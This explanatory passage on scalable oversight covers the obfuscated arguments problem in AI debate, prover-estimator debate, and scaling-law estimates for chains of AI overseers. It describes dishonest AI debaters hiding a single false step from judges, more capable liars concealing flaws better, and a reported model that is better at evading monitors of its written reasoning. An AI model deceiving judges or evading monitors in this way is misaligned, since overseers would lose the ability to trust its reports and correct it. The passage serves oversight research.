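This difficulty is the obfuscated arguments problem from OpenAI's physics debates, which Beth Barnes described in *Debate update* (2020). The opponent knows that one of the argument's many steps must be wrong but can't identify which one.

Suppose the question is whether a 600-digit number is prime, and the number is in fact the product of two large primes. The dishonest debater says that it is prime, divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into a million ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these million claims is false. To identify it, the opponent would have to know roughly where the smaller factor lies, and finding that out is about as hard as factoring the number. If the opponent challenges a claim at random, that claim will almost certainly be true, and the dishonest debater will win.

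The judge can't simply reject arguments like this one, because a debater defending a real prime could present the same million claims, and all of them would be true. The two arguments look the same to both the judge and the debaters.

With prime numbers, the honest debater can also use a quick test to show that a number is not prime without finding any of its factors. But such a test is a separate argument that doesn't show where the false one goes wrong, and many questions have no equivalent test. On those questions, the judge hears a long argument from one debater, and the honest debater can only insist that there must be a mistake in it somewhere.

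Making both debaters more capable does not necessarily solve the problem, because a more capable liar can hide the flaw where it is harder to find. A proof checker solves it for formal mathematics, because a computer examines every step and nobody has to guess which one to challenge. This is another reason the Aaronson-Ambainis proof was easier to oversee than most of what a superhuman AI might produce.

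### Putting a probability on every step

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes to address the problem with a protocol that no longer requires the opponent to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, states how likely each of them is to be true. The prover then disputes one estimate, saying whether it is too high or too low. The AIs repeat this process on that smaller claim until they reach one the judge can decide.

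In the prime-number example, the estimator could give each of the million claims a probability of 99.9999%. This concedes almost everything about any single range. But if the claims were independent, the probability that all of them are true would be:

0.999999^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37

The estimator has therefore accepted each step and still cast serious doubt on the conclusion. To win, the prover would have to show that a particular estimate is wrong. A lying prover that doesn't know where the factor is either can't do that, even though its ignorance protected it before.

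The proposal has a mathematical guarantee that the honest side can win with about as much computation as its opponent. The guarantee requires the honest argument to have what the paper calls stability, which roughly means that its conclusion does not change much when the probabilities of its steps change slightly. The argument from the million ranges is far from stable, because lowering each step from certainty to 99.9999% lowers the conclusion from certainty to about 37%. A debater defending a real prime would therefore need a more stable argument.

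How much the protocol would help overseers depends on how often true answers have stable arguments, and theory alone can't settle that. A conclusion that rests on several separate lines of evidence, such as the age of the Earth, should survive small doubts about any of them. The argument that a large program has no security holes looks much less stable, because every part must be safe, and small doubts about each of a million lines of code add up to a large doubt about the whole program.

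The guarantee also holds only if the AIs have learned to play nearly optimally and the judge decides the smallest claims correctly. Some judges in the nine-task comparison missed logical errors. Dividing a problem into smaller steps helps judges like them only if the final steps are simpler than the steps in that comparison's debates.

### Each generation overseeing the next

People might never have to judge a superhuman AI directly. Developers could use a model they trust to oversee a slightly more capable one, and once they trust that second model, use it to oversee a third. The capability gap would stay small at every step. The overseer could also read a five-million-word record in full, so much of the information gap would disappear too. If oversight develops this way, experiments in which one recent model judges a slightly better one are realistic, and it doesn't matter much that some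 debates fail when the judge is far weaker.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) analysed this plan in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They treat oversight as a contest between an overseer and the system it oversees, and give each side an Elo rating for the task. The rating rises with the model's general ability, except when the model is very bad at the task or already as good as it can get. The overseer's chance of success falls as the other side's rating pulls further ahead, at a rate that depends on the task.

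A simplified calculation shows when intermediate overseers help. Suppose the final system is 400 points above the first trusted overseer. Developers can cover this distance in *n* equal steps, and every step has to succeed. Let *A* be the number of points by which the task favours the overseer. For example, *A* would be high if one mistake were enough to give a dishonest system away. Then:

chance that all steps succeed = [1 / (1 + 10^((400/n − A)/400))]ⁿ

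| Overseer's advantage (A) | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 93% |

Dividing the gap between overseer and AI into smaller steps makes each step more likely to succeed, but it also creates more chances to fail. It helps only if the overseer has an advantage, meaning the easier job. In that case, two steps work better than one, but four work no better than two. Without the advantage, adding steps makes the result worse.

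Engels and colleagues estimated the ratings from four games. For a general gap of 400 points, they calculated that step-by-step oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia (a party game in which players try to identify hidden liars), 10.0% in finding a backdoor in computer code, and 9.4% in a war game. Debate's rate is much higher than the others, but all four are too low for anything dangerous, and they fall further as the gap grows. The figures are projections from games between the models of the time, not observations of superhuman AI, so the comparison between games is more informative than the exact percentages.

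A single ability score may also hide the most important difference between overseer and AI. Transformer reported that GPT-6 Astra outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol by an order of magnitude at solving mathematics problems without written reasoning. An overseer one generation behind in general ability could therefore have been far behind in the skill that lets a model think unobserved. Mowshowitz relays OpenAI's finding that the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests.

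Successive models from one developer may also share blind spots. If every model in the chain finds the same false argument convincing, the small gaps between them offer no protection. A human overseer is less likely to share that weakness, but people tire, read slowly and lack specialist knowledge, and they may respond to flattery or an air of authority in ways that a model would not. They can also spend weeks on one step of an argument and ask colleagues who are independent of the AI, as happened with the Aaronson-Ambainis proof. Tests with model judges alone can't show how these human strengths and weaknesses would balance out.

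Even with a chain of AI overseers, people still have to decide whether to trust the first model and act on what the last one reports. They would be far less capable than the AI being overseen and would know about its work mainly through other AIs. Experiments could study this situation by giving a human judge only a model overseer's verdict and supporting quotations, on problems where the overseer is sometimes wrong, and measuring how often the judge notices its mistakes.
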